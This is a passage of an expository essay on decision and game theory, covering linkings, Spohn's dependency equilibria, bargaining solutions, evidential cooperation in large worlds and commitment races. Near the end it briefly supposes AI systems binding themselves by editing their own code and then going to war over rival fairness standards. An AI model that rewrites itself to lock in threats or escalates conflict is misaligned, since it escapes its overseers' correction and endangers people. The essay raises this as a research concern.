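The copies in the anthropic problems can't inspect each other. Beauty can't examine on Monday how she will think on Tuesday, and the men in the incubator can't see into each other's rooms. They have to rely on already knowing that any other agent in the experiment is a copy, which takes the place of MIRROR's comparison of code.

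Copies who know they are alike can infer that they will both accept a linking or both reject it, but not which. A causal theorist won't accept "If I accept the linking, my copy will too" as a reason to accept it, because that reasoning already treats their decisions as linked. She could instead rely on a commitment that the copies' common ancestor made, or on a rule like module N that was part of how both copies reasoned before they separated.

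### When to commit

The effect of a commitment also depends on what the agent knew when she made it. Armstrong illustrates this with Adam and Eve, an example Bostrom first used to criticise the self-sampling assumption (SSA). If the couple conceive, they will have trillions of trillions of descendants, and SSA makes it extremely unlikely that they would then be the first two people, so they should be almost certain that they won't conceive. Bostrom points out the absurd consequence that they could get a meal by firmly resolving to have sex unless an edible animal wanders into their cave.

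In Armstrong's version, the first coupon pays Adam and Eve £1 each if they have no descendants, and the second pays them £1 each if they do. If the chance of conception is 50%, selfish adults who know who they are value the coupons equally. Selfish babies who don't yet know who they are count as linked and value the first coupon about 0.5 · 10²⁴ times as highly as the second.

Armstrong distinguishes four cases, which differ in whether the agents were ever ignorant of who they were and whether they keep commitments.

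| Agents | First coupon's value relative to the second, before they know who they are | The same, once they know |
|---|---|---|
| Never ignorant | No such stage | Equal |
| Ignorant at first, unable to commit | About 0.5 · 10²⁴ times as much | Equal |
| Ignorant at first, able to commit | About 0.5 · 10²⁴ times as much | About 0.5 · 10²⁴ times as much |
| Never ignorant, but keep the commitments they would have made | No such stage | About 0.5 · 10²⁴ times as much |

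Unlike the brand, the babies' commitment doesn't leave the agents better off once they know who they are. Suppose Adam holds 1,000 of the second coupon and someone offers him one of the first in exchange for all of them. He would be giving up an expected £500 for an expected 50p, by the outside probabilities, and his descendants would gain nothing. As an adult, he would refuse unless he had bound himself as a baby. The baby found the policy attractive only because, in the world where Adam loses the £1,000, the baby would almost certainly have been someone else.

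Diachronic consistency applies only to an agent whose preferences stay the same, so it doesn't settle whether Adam should keep the commitment. As a baby, he wanted money for whoever he turned out to be, but as an adult he wants it for Adam.

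## Correlated beliefs as an equilibrium

A linking sorts joint decisions into possible and impossible ones. Agents who are merely similar may want to believe something weaker, for instance that they will probably decide alike. Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium allows for this. It is probably the closest thing in game theory to a self-confirming linking, though Spohn doesn't discuss linkings. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), Spohn recalls that he thought of the idea in 1982 and dismissed it as nonsense, because it seemed to need two acts that each cause the other.

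### Three kinds of equilibrium

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose an act. A joint distribution p gives a probability to every pair of acts, and Spohn interprets it as a set of beliefs about what the players will do. Write p(b | a) for the probability that Bob does b given that Ann does a, and u(a, b) for Ann's payoff. The conditional expected utility of act a for Ann is

V(a) = Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b),

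where the sum runs over all of Bob's acts. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that Ann performs with positive probability has the highest V of all her acts, and the same holds for Bob.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent, so Ann has the same expectations of Bob whatever she does. Conditioning on her own choice then makes no difference, so every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

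Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, allows the choices to depend on each other. We can imagine a mediator who picks a pair of acts at random and tells each player only their own act. The mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player would gain by disobeying. But when Ann considers disobeying, she keeps the beliefs about Bob that she formed from her instruction, whereas in a dependency equilibrium her beliefs about him change with the act she is considering.

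The game of hawk and dove shows how much this matters. Two doves get 6 each, two hawks get nothing, and a hawk facing a dove gets 7 while the dove gets 2. Suppose the mediator picks two doves half the time and each of the two mixed pairs a quarter of the time. If Ann is told "dove", she thinks Bob is a dove with probability 2/3. Obeying and playing hawk are then both worth 14/3, so she has no reason to disobey. Before the instructions, each player expects 5.25. If the mediator picked two doves any more often, Ann would play hawk even when told "dove".

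| | Highest payoff that both players can get in hawk and dove |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4.67 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 5.25 |
| Dependency equilibrium | 6 |

### The prisoner's dilemma

A mediator can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because Ann gains by defecting whatever she infers about Bob from her instruction, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Spohn finds a family of dependency equilibria, one for each number x between 0 and 1.

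| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Ann defects | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

The top row sums to x, so Ann cooperates with probability x. If she does, Bob cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2, and her expected payoff is 2 · (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x. If she defects, Bob cooperates with probability x/2, and her expected payoff is 3 · x/2 + 1 · (1 − x/2), which is also 1 + x. The table is symmetric, so Bob's figures are the same. At x = 0 both players defect and get 1, and at x = 1 both cooperate and get 2.

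For every x in between, Bob's probability of cooperating is exactly 1/2 higher if Ann cooperates than if she defects. His cooperation is worth 2 units to her, so this difference is worth 1 unit, which is what she gives up by cooperating. At x = 1/2, Bob has a 3/4 chance of choosing as Ann does, whichever act she chooses. That probability was the threshold at which cooperating became worthwhile for an agent unsure whether the other player would choose as she did.

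A second family is lopsided. At its extreme, the players give probability 1/3 each to mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and Ann defecting while Bob cooperates. Ann expects 2 from either act, while Bob expects only 1. The imbalance can't go further, because defecting guarantees Bob at least 1. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove in the working paper *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that no dependency equilibrium gives a player less than she can guarantee herself with a single act.

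This rules out certainty that Ann will cooperate and Bob will defect, since Ann would get 0. That outcome passed the self-confirmation test as a linking if Ann treated defecting as unavailable. Spohn's definition is stricter because it requires a value for the act she rejects.

### Acts with probability zero

Mutual cooperation itself raises a difficulty because, if Ann is certain to cooperate, defecting has no conditional expected utility. The probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects is zero divided by zero.

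Spohn solves this by considering a sequence of distributions that converge to p and give every pair of acts a positive probability. Every act has a value in each of these distributions, and he compares the limits of those values. He calls p a dependency equilibrium if, for at least one such sequence, the acts each player actually performs have the highest limit among that player's acts.

The result can depend on the sequence. Each of the following beliefs is compatible with near certainty that both players will cooperate.

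| What Ann expects of Bob if she defects | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| He defects too, as an exact copy would | 1 | 2 |
| He is equally likely to do either, as in Spohn's family when x approaches 1 | 2 | 2 |
| He still cooperates, because the choices are independent | 3 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation fails only under the last belief, which is the causal theorist's. Since Spohn requires just one suitable sequence, mutual cooperation counts as an equilibrium. His definition therefore fills the gap in the definition of a self-confirming linking, but it lets the players believe almost anything about acts they don't perform, as long as the belief supports the acts they do perform.

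The one remaining constraint is that Ann's and Bob's beliefs must come from the same distributions. A variation on a game in the working paper shows its effect. Each player can stay, leave by the left door, or leave by the right door. Each gets 2 if both stay and 3 if only one leaves. If both leave, Ann gets 5 and Bob gets nothing when they use different doors, and the payoffs are reversed when they use the same door.

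Staying is not a dependency equilibrium, because Ann and Bob can't both be pessimistic about leaving under the same distribution. A player who assumed the worst would expect nothing from leaving and would stay. But someone who leaves alone gets 3, and two who leave together average 2.5, so at least one way of leaving must be worth more than 2 to Ann or Bob.

Spohn used limits because he thought game theorists would find them more familiar, but he prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they exist even for acts with probability zero. The working paper shows that the two methods give essentially the same equilibria. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that a slightly stricter definition, which other authors proposed, would have the drawback of excluding some Nash equilibria.

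### Why there are so many

Spohn proves that if a pure outcome is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium. ("Pure" means that each player performs a definite act.)

Let the outcome be (a\*, b\*), and let q be the joint distribution of the Nash equilibrium. Assume first that q gives every pair of acts a positive probability. For each whole number r, mix the two:

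p_r = (1 − 1/r) · [certainty of (a\*, b\*)] + (1/r) · q.

1. As r grows, p_r approaches certainty that the players will choose a\* and b\*.
2. Given that Ann does a\*, Bob almost certainly does b\*, so the value of a\* to her approaches u(a\*, b\*).
3. Any other act of Ann's gets its probability entirely from q. The players' choices are independent in q, so if she performs that act, she expects Bob to follow his Nash strategy. The act is then worth at most her Nash payoff, or q would not be a Nash equilibrium.
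4. Her Nash payoff is at most u(a\*, b\*), by assumption. No act is therefore worth more to her than a\*, and the same argument applies to Bob.

If q leaves out some acts, Spohn adds them with very small probabilities, chosen so that each player still expects the other's Nash strategy in response.

In the prisoner's dilemma, q is mutual defection. Apart from those small additions, p_r divides all the probability between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it represents the linking "we will decide the same". The copies in Armstrong's theory also compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, 2 against 1.

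Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus extend the result to any number of players, and to outcomes at least as good for everyone as any dependency equilibrium. The extended result still doesn't cover every dependency equilibrium. In a small ultimatum game, Ann divides $4, taking either $3 or $2, and Bob accepts or rejects. If he rejects, both get nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is for Ann to take $3 and Bob to accept. The even split is worse for Ann than this equilibrium, so the result doesn't apply. But the even split is still a dependency equilibrium if Ann thinks Bob would reject the unequal split with probability at least 1/3.

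Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) note in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* that a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria. Dependency equilibria usually form continuous families. When every act has positive probability, the equations for two players leave one quantity free if each player has two acts, like x in the table above, and four if each has three. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies concepts between Nash and dependency equilibria, which allow only some of the players' choices to depend on each other.

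Many of these equilibria are bad for the players. In the Hi-Lo game, two players get 2 each if both choose *high*, 1 each if both choose *low*, and 0 if they choose differently. If they are certain that they will choose differently, each expects a payoff of 0 from either act. Neither act is better, so the belief is a dependency equilibrium.

Something similar happens in matching pennies if one player believes his opponent will always outguess him, and so expects to lose whichever side he shows. He could win half the time by tossing his coin, if his opponent couldn't predict the toss, but the definition compares only definite acts.

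Hi-Lo also shows how dependency equilibria differ from self-confirming linkings. Both players are indifferent, so their preferences allow them both to choose *high*, which would make their belief that they would differ false. When a dependency equilibrium leaves players indifferent, something other than their preferences must produce the correlation they believe in. The concept also doesn't help to choose among equilibria, a task Spohn leaves to bargaining theory.

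### Players with different aims and information

So far, Ann and Bob have known each other's payoffs. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, extends dependency equilibria to players who don't. He considers agents in distant parts of a very large universe who can't communicate and may value different things. They may still reason alike, and so have evidence about each other's choices. If each gives some weight to what the others value, all of them might do better by their own standards.

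In Treutlein's model, each player has a type, which consists of her values and her circumstances. She knows her own type and has beliefs about everyone else's. A strategy specifies what each type would do. In a dependency equilibrium, every act that a type might perform has the highest expected utility, conditional on performing it. Treutlein also allows a continuous range of acts, because these agents would be deciding how to divide their resources.

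He proves that if a strategy makes some types better off than a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (the usual version of Nash equilibrium for players with such uncertainty) and makes none worse off, it is a dependency equilibrium. Conversely, a dependency equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Suppose there are many players of two types. Each player can give up 1 unit for her own type's cause to produce 3 for the other's. Without correlation, nobody would do this. If everybody does it, each player's cause loses 1 unit for every other player of her type and gains 3 for every player of the other type. Let m be the proportion of the other players who she believes are of the other type. She expects a net gain if 3m > 1 − m, which means m > 1/4. If both types meet this condition, the exchange is a dependency equilibrium, even though neither type influences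 the other.

### The causal objection

If Bob saw what Ann did and responded, his act would depend causally on hers. But in a dependency equilibrium, Ann's act also depends on Bob's, and two acts can't each cause the other. In the games discussed here, neither act is supposed to affect the other.

Spohn's reply starts from Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. For example, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. A common cause could also correlate the players' acts without any causal loop.

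To find the common cause, Spohn asks what causes an act. His answer is the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which she acts. An ordinary decision model describes this situation but doesn't include it as a cause. Spohn's reflexive decision theory, which builds on work by Ellery Eells from 1982, does include it, so an agent can take account of what her decision causes besides the act.

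The toxin puzzle is the simplest example. A man will receive $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight finds that he intends to drink an unpleasant toxin at noon the next day. By noon, he either has the money or doesn't, so drinking seems pointless. But if he foresees this, he can't form the intention at midnight. Spohn says the man should decide at midnight to drink and then carry out the decision. The decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and the money is worth more to him than avoiding the toxin.

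Spohn treats Newcomb's problem similarly. If the predictor detects a decision the agent has already made, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put the $1,000,000 in it. A causal theorist who evaluates decisions instead of acts should therefore take one box. Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1978, and he set out his new position at length in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012).

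The order of events is essential. If some earlier event caused both the decision and the prediction, the decision has no effect on the prediction, and Spohn agrees that the agent should take both boxes. Likewise, he says the smoker's gene gives her no reason to stop. To place the decision before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, he suggests that an agent facing the boxes can regard herself as having decided long ago, perhaps when she first became rational, even if she has never thought about the problem before.

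In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's decision situation has to influence the other's. Spohn thinks this is possible because the situations develop over time, so each can influence the other before either player acts. In the working paper's example, the two prisoners have committed crimes together for years and have formed beliefs about each other that they needn't give up when the police separate them. If their decisions are entangled in this way, each can cooperate on the grounds that her decision affects the other's.

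### Does the reply work?

A common cause removes the causal loop, but doesn't by itself justify cooperating. The smoker's gene is a common cause of smoking and cancer, and Spohn still tells her to smoke. His case for cooperation requires Ann's decision to influence Bob's. That might be true of old partners in crime, but it isn't true of Jack and Roger in the incubator. The machine that made them explains why they choose alike, and neither man's decision affects the other's. By Spohn's own standard, they are in the smoker's position. His argument fits Sleeping Beauty better, because a decision she makes on Sunday can cause what she does at both wakings.

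Spohn raises another objection in a dialogue between a defender of his view and a sceptic. Suppose Ann's decision is entangled with Bob's, and both intend to cooperate. Ann can still reconsider in her cell and defect, and she would be better off doing so. Bob can do the same, so the entanglement seems to break down.

The defender calls this the hardest question. In the toxin puzzle, a person makes the commitment to herself and loses the money if she wasn't really committed at midnight. Ann's commitment in the prisoner's dilemma is to Bob, and breaking it harms him instead of her. The defender suggests that joint commitments might also bind rational people, but he doesn't explain why breaking one would be irrational for Ann.

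The defender then retreats to the weaker claim that players may see themselves as entangled, so that cooperating is one rational option. Before the dialogue, Spohn had said that full rationality demands cooperation. The weaker claim would still matter in a game repeated a known number of times. The usual argument is that rational players must defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. If cooperation is also rational in a single round, the first step of this argument fails.

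The stronger claim has a further problem. Spohn objects that the mirror principle allows mutual defection, but so does his own theory, because mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium. Players who know that they both maximise conditional expected utility can't infer from this alone that they will cooperate. They need another rule, such as choosing an equilibrium only if no other is better for both players, and Spohn assumes that rational players will follow such a rule. The later working paper is more cautious and leaves the choice of equilibrium open.

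### How players might acquire these beliefs

The working paper offers two accounts of how players could reach a dependency equilibrium. On one account, if they all know the joint distribution and know that everyone maximises conditional expected utility, their beliefs must form such an equilibrium. The paper acknowledges that this result is trivial, but says the same of the corresponding result for Nash equilibria.

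The other account involves learning. In a standard model, each player records how often the other has performed each act and expects the same frequencies in future. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus suggest that players instead record how often each pair of acts has occurred together, so that past correlations affect what a player expects from each of her own acts. They prove that if their process converges, it converges to a dependency equilibrium, but it may never converge. They also consider two simpler learning rules, which can gradually weaken the correlation because the rules adjust each player's probabilities separately.

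Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a related idea for artificial agents that learn to predict their own actions along with everything else they observe. Such an agent can discover that others resemble it and treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. If its initial hypotheses include the true description of its world, it converges towards what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, a concept partly inspired by Spohn's work. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is approximately the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs about similarity may be wrong, so Meulemans and colleagues define a separate embedded equilibrium for the case in which they are correct.

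## Why choosing a linking may require bargaining

Several linkings can be self-confirming for the same agents, and Armstrong admits that there may be none that all the agents prefer to the rest. They would then have to negotiate, and he has no theory of how they should do it. He therefore considers anthropic decision theory (ADT) incomplete until it has a fair way of dividing gains, or at least one that the agents accept.

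Sleeping Beauty doesn't raise this problem, because her copies are identical. If two copies follow the same strategy, neither can expect to gain at the other's expense, so they rank strategies in the same order.

The copies could still disagree if they had some way to distinguish themselves. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, numbered 1 and 2 on the inside of the door. One possible strategy is "cooperate in room 1 and defect in room 2", which gives 0 to the copy in room 1 and 3 to the copy in room 2. Before they read the numbers, both copies value this strategy at 1.5 and would prefer that both cooperate, which gives each of them 2. After they read the numbers, the copy in room 2 would prefer the strategy that gives her 3.

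Learning one's own valuation of the coupon can have the same effect. At 68p, both agents preferred the plan "buy only if you have the 5p bonus" before they knew their valuations. An agent who learns that she has the bonus prefers that both buy, which is worth 3p to her. An agent who learns that she doesn't have it values the plan at 8p and both buying at −2p. If only one of them has the bonus, they prefer different linkings. They may also disagree about when to choose, since the agent without the bonus would like to hold the other to the plan they both preferred in advance.

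### Alice and Bob

Treutlein gives an example in which two agents have a continuous range of compromises open to them. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can divide their units between Alice's goal and Bob's. A unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her, whoever spends it. Bob's goal has diminishing returns. If Alice spends *a* on it and Bob spends *b*, their utilities are

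Alice: (10 − a) + (5 − b)
Bob: √(2a) + √(2b).

If they act separately, each spends everything on their own goal. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. CDT's linking gives the same outcome, because neither agent's spending affects the other's.

They could both do better. Suppose Alice moves one unit to Bob's goal and Bob moves one to hers. Alice still has 10. Bob loses about 0.33 from his own spending but gains 1.41 from Alice's, so he now has about 4.24. Returns diminish separately on each agent's spending, so a given total spent on Bob's goal benefits him most when both contribute equally. We can therefore focus on compromises in which each spends the same amount, *s*, on Bob's goal.

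One possible linking is "each of us will spend s on Bob's goal, or each of us will spend only on our own". If both believe it, Alice compares 15 − 2s with 10 and compromises if s is below 2.5, while Bob compares 2√(2s) with √10 and compromises if s is above 1.25. For any s between 1.25 and 2.5, both compromise, so the linking comes true. At s = 1 only Alice would compromise, and at s = 3 only Bob would, so those linkings fail.

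| s | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |

Alice wants s to be as low as possible and Bob wants it to be as high as possible. A rule against linkings that are worse for everyone would eliminate CDT's linking here, but it wouldn't narrow the range of s, because any change in s that helps one of them hurts the other.

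### Dividing the gain

Bargaining theory studies how to choose from such a range. The theory starts from a disagreement point, the outcome that the players get if they settle on no compromise. The best-known proposal is John Nash's from 1950, which is to maximise the product of the players' gains over that point. For Alice and Bob, the product is

(5 − 2s) × (2√(2s) − √10).

To find the maximum, let v be Bob's utility, so s = v²/8. The product becomes (5 − v²/4)(v − √10), and its slope is zero when 3v² − 2√10·v − 20 = 0. The positive solution is v ≈ 3.84, which makes s about 1.85. Alice gets about 11.31, a gain of 1.31, and Bob gets about 3.84, a gain of 0.68.

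One reason to multiply the gains is that Nash's solution is the only one that meets five conditions, each plausible on its own.

- Nobody ends up worse off than at the disagreement point.
- No other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another.
- The scale on which we measure a player's utility makes no difference. If we doubled all of Bob's figures, every product would double and the same s would still be best.
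- Swapping the players' names makes no difference.
- Removing outcomes that the players wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome they choose.

Economists have also derived Nash's solution from models of haggling. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, players take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is some chance that the talks collapse. As that chance approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution.

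The main alternative to Nash's solution is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975. It replaces the fifth condition, which Nash's critics dislike because it can leave a player no better off when her opportunities improve. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead give every player the same fraction of her largest possible gain. The most Alice could get is 15, if both agents spent everything on her, which is a gain of 5. The most Bob could get is about 7.63, a gain of 4.47. At s ≈ 2.02, each receives about 19% of their largest possible gain, which leaves Alice with 10.96 and Bob with 4.02.

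That calculation allows each player's best outcome to be one that the other would never accept. If we count only outcomes that leave neither player worse off than before, Alice's best is 12.5 and Bob's is 4.47. The solution then moves to s ≈ 1.85, which is almost identical to Nash's.

Treutlein prefers Nash's solution, partly because of a case with three players, two of whom share a goal. The players start with utilities of 2, 2 and 1, and have one unit of extra utility to divide between the two goals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits it evenly, while Nash's solution gives two thirds to the shared goal. Nash's split seems fair for three separate people, but it depends on how we count players, and a thousand linked copies of Alice might count as a thousand players or as one.

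### Adding up utilities

A simpler idea is for everyone to maximise the sum of everyone's utility, once they have put the utilities on a common scale. There is something right about this. Treutlein proves that if all the players maximise the same weighted sum, with a positive weight for each player, then nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. If their weights differ, some gains go to waste. (The proof assumes that each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the players. The second half also assumes that each player's options form a set with a smooth boundary.)

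Nash's solution for Alice and Bob amounts to counting each unit of Bob's utility as about 1.92 units of Alice's. Both agents then spend on Bob's goal until another unit of the resource would add no more weighted utility there than it would if spent on Alice's goal.

Choosing the weights in advance can leave a player worse off than if she had stayed out of the arrangement. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld discussed the suggestion of rescaling the utilities so that they all have the same variance. In a counterexample by Treutlein, the first player can give up 1 unit to give the second player 3. The second player has nothing to offer in return, because the act he prefers is already the best one for her. If each does what is best for themselves, both get 0. Their payoffs have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so the rescaling gives them equal weight, and the sum is highest if the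 first player makes the sacrifice. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by staying out.

Armstrong's own proposal has the same defect. In 2013 he suggested rescaling each player's payoffs so that her disagreement payoff is 0 and the best payoff she could hope for is 1, as in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and then maximising the sum. He argued that this gives agents a higher expected utility before they know which bargains they will face. For Alice and Bob, the sum is highest at s = 0.625, where Alice gets 13.75 and Bob gets 2.24, less than the 3.16 he could have had by himself. Bob would refuse this compromise, so the corresponding linking isn't self-confirming.

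| Method | s | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, best of all outcomes | 2.02 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, best of acceptable outcomes | 1.85 | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Armstrong's sum of 2013 | 0.63 | 13.75 | 2.24 |

Treutlein argues that an agent always has some beliefs about whether a particular compromise will benefit it, and won't take part if it expects a loss. Treutlein is responding to the suggestion that an agent might accept an occasional loss under a rule that benefits it on average.

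### Bargaining without contact

Treutlein designed his model for evidential cooperation in large worlds, an idea that Oesterheld set out in 2017. The agents in the model live in civilisations too far apart ever to affect one another, and they hope to gain by giving some weight to one another's goals. Unlike real negotiators, they can't propose terms or haggle until they agree on a number, and nobody can enforce an agreement.

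Oesterheld thought the idea might change what altruists should do. For example, campaigning for one's own moral values could be pointless if it is evidence that agents with other values are campaigning for theirs.

Such agents could still imagine a negotiation and act on the result, provided they all imagined the same one. They need a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange town might both go to the railway station. Treutlein thinks Nash's solution is a good candidate because it is simple, it follows from plausible conditions, and several models of haggling lead to it. He also reports that Google Scholar searches consistently find more than ten times as many papers about it as about the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though he grants that Nash's fame and the earlier publication of his solution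 may explain some of the difference.

He acknowledges that this is a judgement about psychology, and he lists as an open problem whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose Nash's solution, others probably will too". A deeper difficulty is that an agent needs to know what the others would do given each of its own choices, but they are trying to work out the same thing about it. Its beliefs about them therefore depend partly on how it decides to respond to them, so it can't settle those beliefs before choosing. Max Daniel, who read a draft, said this difficulty was among his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans.

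Missing the focal point matters more in some cases than in others. Suppose Alice and Bob each act on the linking that suits them, with s = 1.3 for Alice and s = 2.4 for Bob. Both linkings turn out false, but Alice gets 11.3 and Bob gets 3.80, almost as much as under Nash's solution. By contrast, when Ann and Bob want to go to the same concert but each expects to get their way, they end up with nothing.

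Even agents who agree on the final utilities may not know what each of them has to do. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of two players can divide one unit of utility between them in any proportion, and can even take some from one player to give to the other. Both know that Nash's solution is 1 each. The first player could contribute 2 to herself and −1 to the second player, expecting his contributions to bring the totals to 1 each. If he instead contributes 0.5 to each, she gets 2.5 and he gets −0.5, which is less than the 0 he would get without any compromise. This can't happen if the set of achievable utilities has a strictly curved boundary, because then only one combination of contributions leads to each efficient outcome. Treutlein expects the problem to be rare, and in this example the even split would be an obvious choice for both players.

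The agents may also doubt whether enough others with different goals exist. Suppose there are two types of agent with equal resources, and that what each agent spends on a goal is worth the square root of the amount. Each agent believes that a proportion *p* of the others are of the other type. If everyone devotes a share *x* to the other type's goal, each agent expects, per other agent, a utility of

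(1 − p)√(1 − x) + p√x.

When p is 1/2, the best share is 1/2, and everyone expects about 41% more than if they had all kept to their own goals. When p is 1/4, the best share falls to 1/10 and the gain to about 5%. When p is 1/10, the gain is only about 0.6%. Armstrong named this effect "double decrease". An agent who thinks there are few potential partners expects to receive less and is also willing to give less. Treutlein shows that the gains shrink more slowly if the returns to spending are logarithmic.

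### Threats

So far the disagreement point has been the outcome of acting separately. That is natural when someone can walk away from a negotiation, but agents without contact can't negotiate. They only form beliefs about one another and act, so it isn't obvious which outcome should be the disagreement point.

Nash suggested in 1953 that each player would announce what they would do if the talks failed, choosing it to improve their share if the talks succeeded. Alice and Bob have little scope for this, since each already gives the other nothing when they act separately. The choice of what to do if talks fail matters a great deal in the following game, which is Treutlein's with the acts renamed. The first player chooses the row, and her payoff is listed first.

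| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If the players act separately, the first plays Bottom, the second plays Middle, and each gets 3. With that as the disagreement point, Nash's bargaining solution is Top and Left, which gives them 4 each. But the second player can threaten to play Right, which would lower his payoff from 3 to 2 and hers from 3 to −3. If the disagreement point is Bottom and Right, the solution is for her to play Top while he plays Left a quarter of the time and Middle otherwise. He then expects 4.75 and she expects 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would have got without bargaining.

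Linkings have the same weakness. Suppose both players believe "we will accept those terms, or we will play Bottom and Right". She would get 2.5 by accepting and −3 by refusing, and he would get 4.75 and 2, so both accept and the linking is self-confirming. If the alternative were Bottom and Middle, she would get 3 by refusing, so she would refuse. The test takes the alternative from the linking itself, so a linking can pass because of a threat it contains. Requiring a dependency equilibrium would not help, since Treutlein proves that Nash's solution with threats is one.

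Treutlein doubts that threats should count. A threat works only if a player can commit to doing something she would rather not do, and a rational opponent might refuse on principle to give in. Distant civilisations don't actually threaten each other, but they don't actually bargain either, so if an imaginary negotiation is relevant to what they should do, imaginary threats may be too. Treutlein mentions a possible remedy, a threat-resistant bargaining solution called the ROSE value that was introduced in 2022, but he doesn't apply it to his model.

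### Smaller groups

With more than two agents, some may do better by excluding the others. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of the first two players can produce 3 for themselves alone, 2.5 for each of the pair, or 2 for each of all three players. The third player can produce 3 for herself or 0.5 for each of the others. If all three act separately, they get 3 each. Nash's bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, though she contributes least. But if the first two link their decisions only with each other, they can get 5 each whatever she does.

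A compromise is stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving it. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core. In this example, the core contains the outcome where the pair get 5 each and the third player gets 3, but it doesn't contain Nash's solution.

Whether a stable compromise exists depends on how the remaining players respond when a group breaks away. Treutlein proves that one always exists if everyone knows the game, each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the players, and the remaining players don't hurt anyone merely as a punishment. They may still form groups of their own and choose whichever efficient compromise is worst for those who left. The assumption about utility excludes, for example, someone who cares about the average happiness of everyone in the universe.

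If outsiders go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable compromise. Suppose the first two players each have a private goal, and pursuing it also benefits the third player. When all three act separately, they get 5, 5 and 15. A compromise among all three could raise this to 6, 6 and 17. But the first two also share a goal that does nothing for the third player, and by pursuing it together they can get 8 each, which leaves her with 5. No outcome satisfies all three, because she won't accept less than the 15 she gets when everyone acts separately, and the other two won't accept less than 8 each.

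Treutlein regards this as a strong argument against using separate action as the disagreement point. He suggests instead that each player's disagreement payoff should be what she could get alone if the others made the efficient compromises that were worst for her, and he expects this to lead to a stable solution. But it seems to fail in his own example. Each disagreement payoff there is 5, and the Nash bargaining solution gives the players 7, 7 and 11. The first two players would still leave, because together they can get 8 each without the third.

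### Racing to commit

Agents who can bind themselves may try to settle the choice of linking before anyone else does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone created them out of malice. Such agents give in to any credible commitment when they expect a better outcome from giving in than from resisting.

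Suppose Alice commits to compromising at s = 1.3 or not at all. If Bob learns of this before making his own commitment, he accepts, because he gets 3.22 with the compromise and 3.16 without it. Alice then gets 12.4. If Bob commits first, he could insist on s = 2.4, which gives him 4.38 and Alice 10.2. If both make these commitments without knowing what the other has done, there is no compromise, and Alice gets 10 and Bob 3.16. Similarly, in the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but they crash if both have committed not to swerve.

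To count as committing first, an agent only needs the other to take its commitment into account, whichever of them committed earlier in time. The problem can therefore arise between agents who have no contact and only reason about each other. Thinking for longer may even be a disadvantage, because an agent who works out what the other has committed to will adapt to it. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

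Kokotajlo is concerned about AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by editing their own code. He imagines two that have each resolved to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One judges fairness by Nash's solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet, they go to war.

One proposed defence is to refuse unfair demands just often enough that making them brings no advantage. If Bob thinks Nash's solution is fair, he thinks Alice is entitled to a gain of 1.31. Her demand for s = 1.3 would give her a gain of 2.4. Bob can accept it with a probability of about 54%, slightly below 1.31/2.4, so that on average she gains less by making the demand than by being fair.

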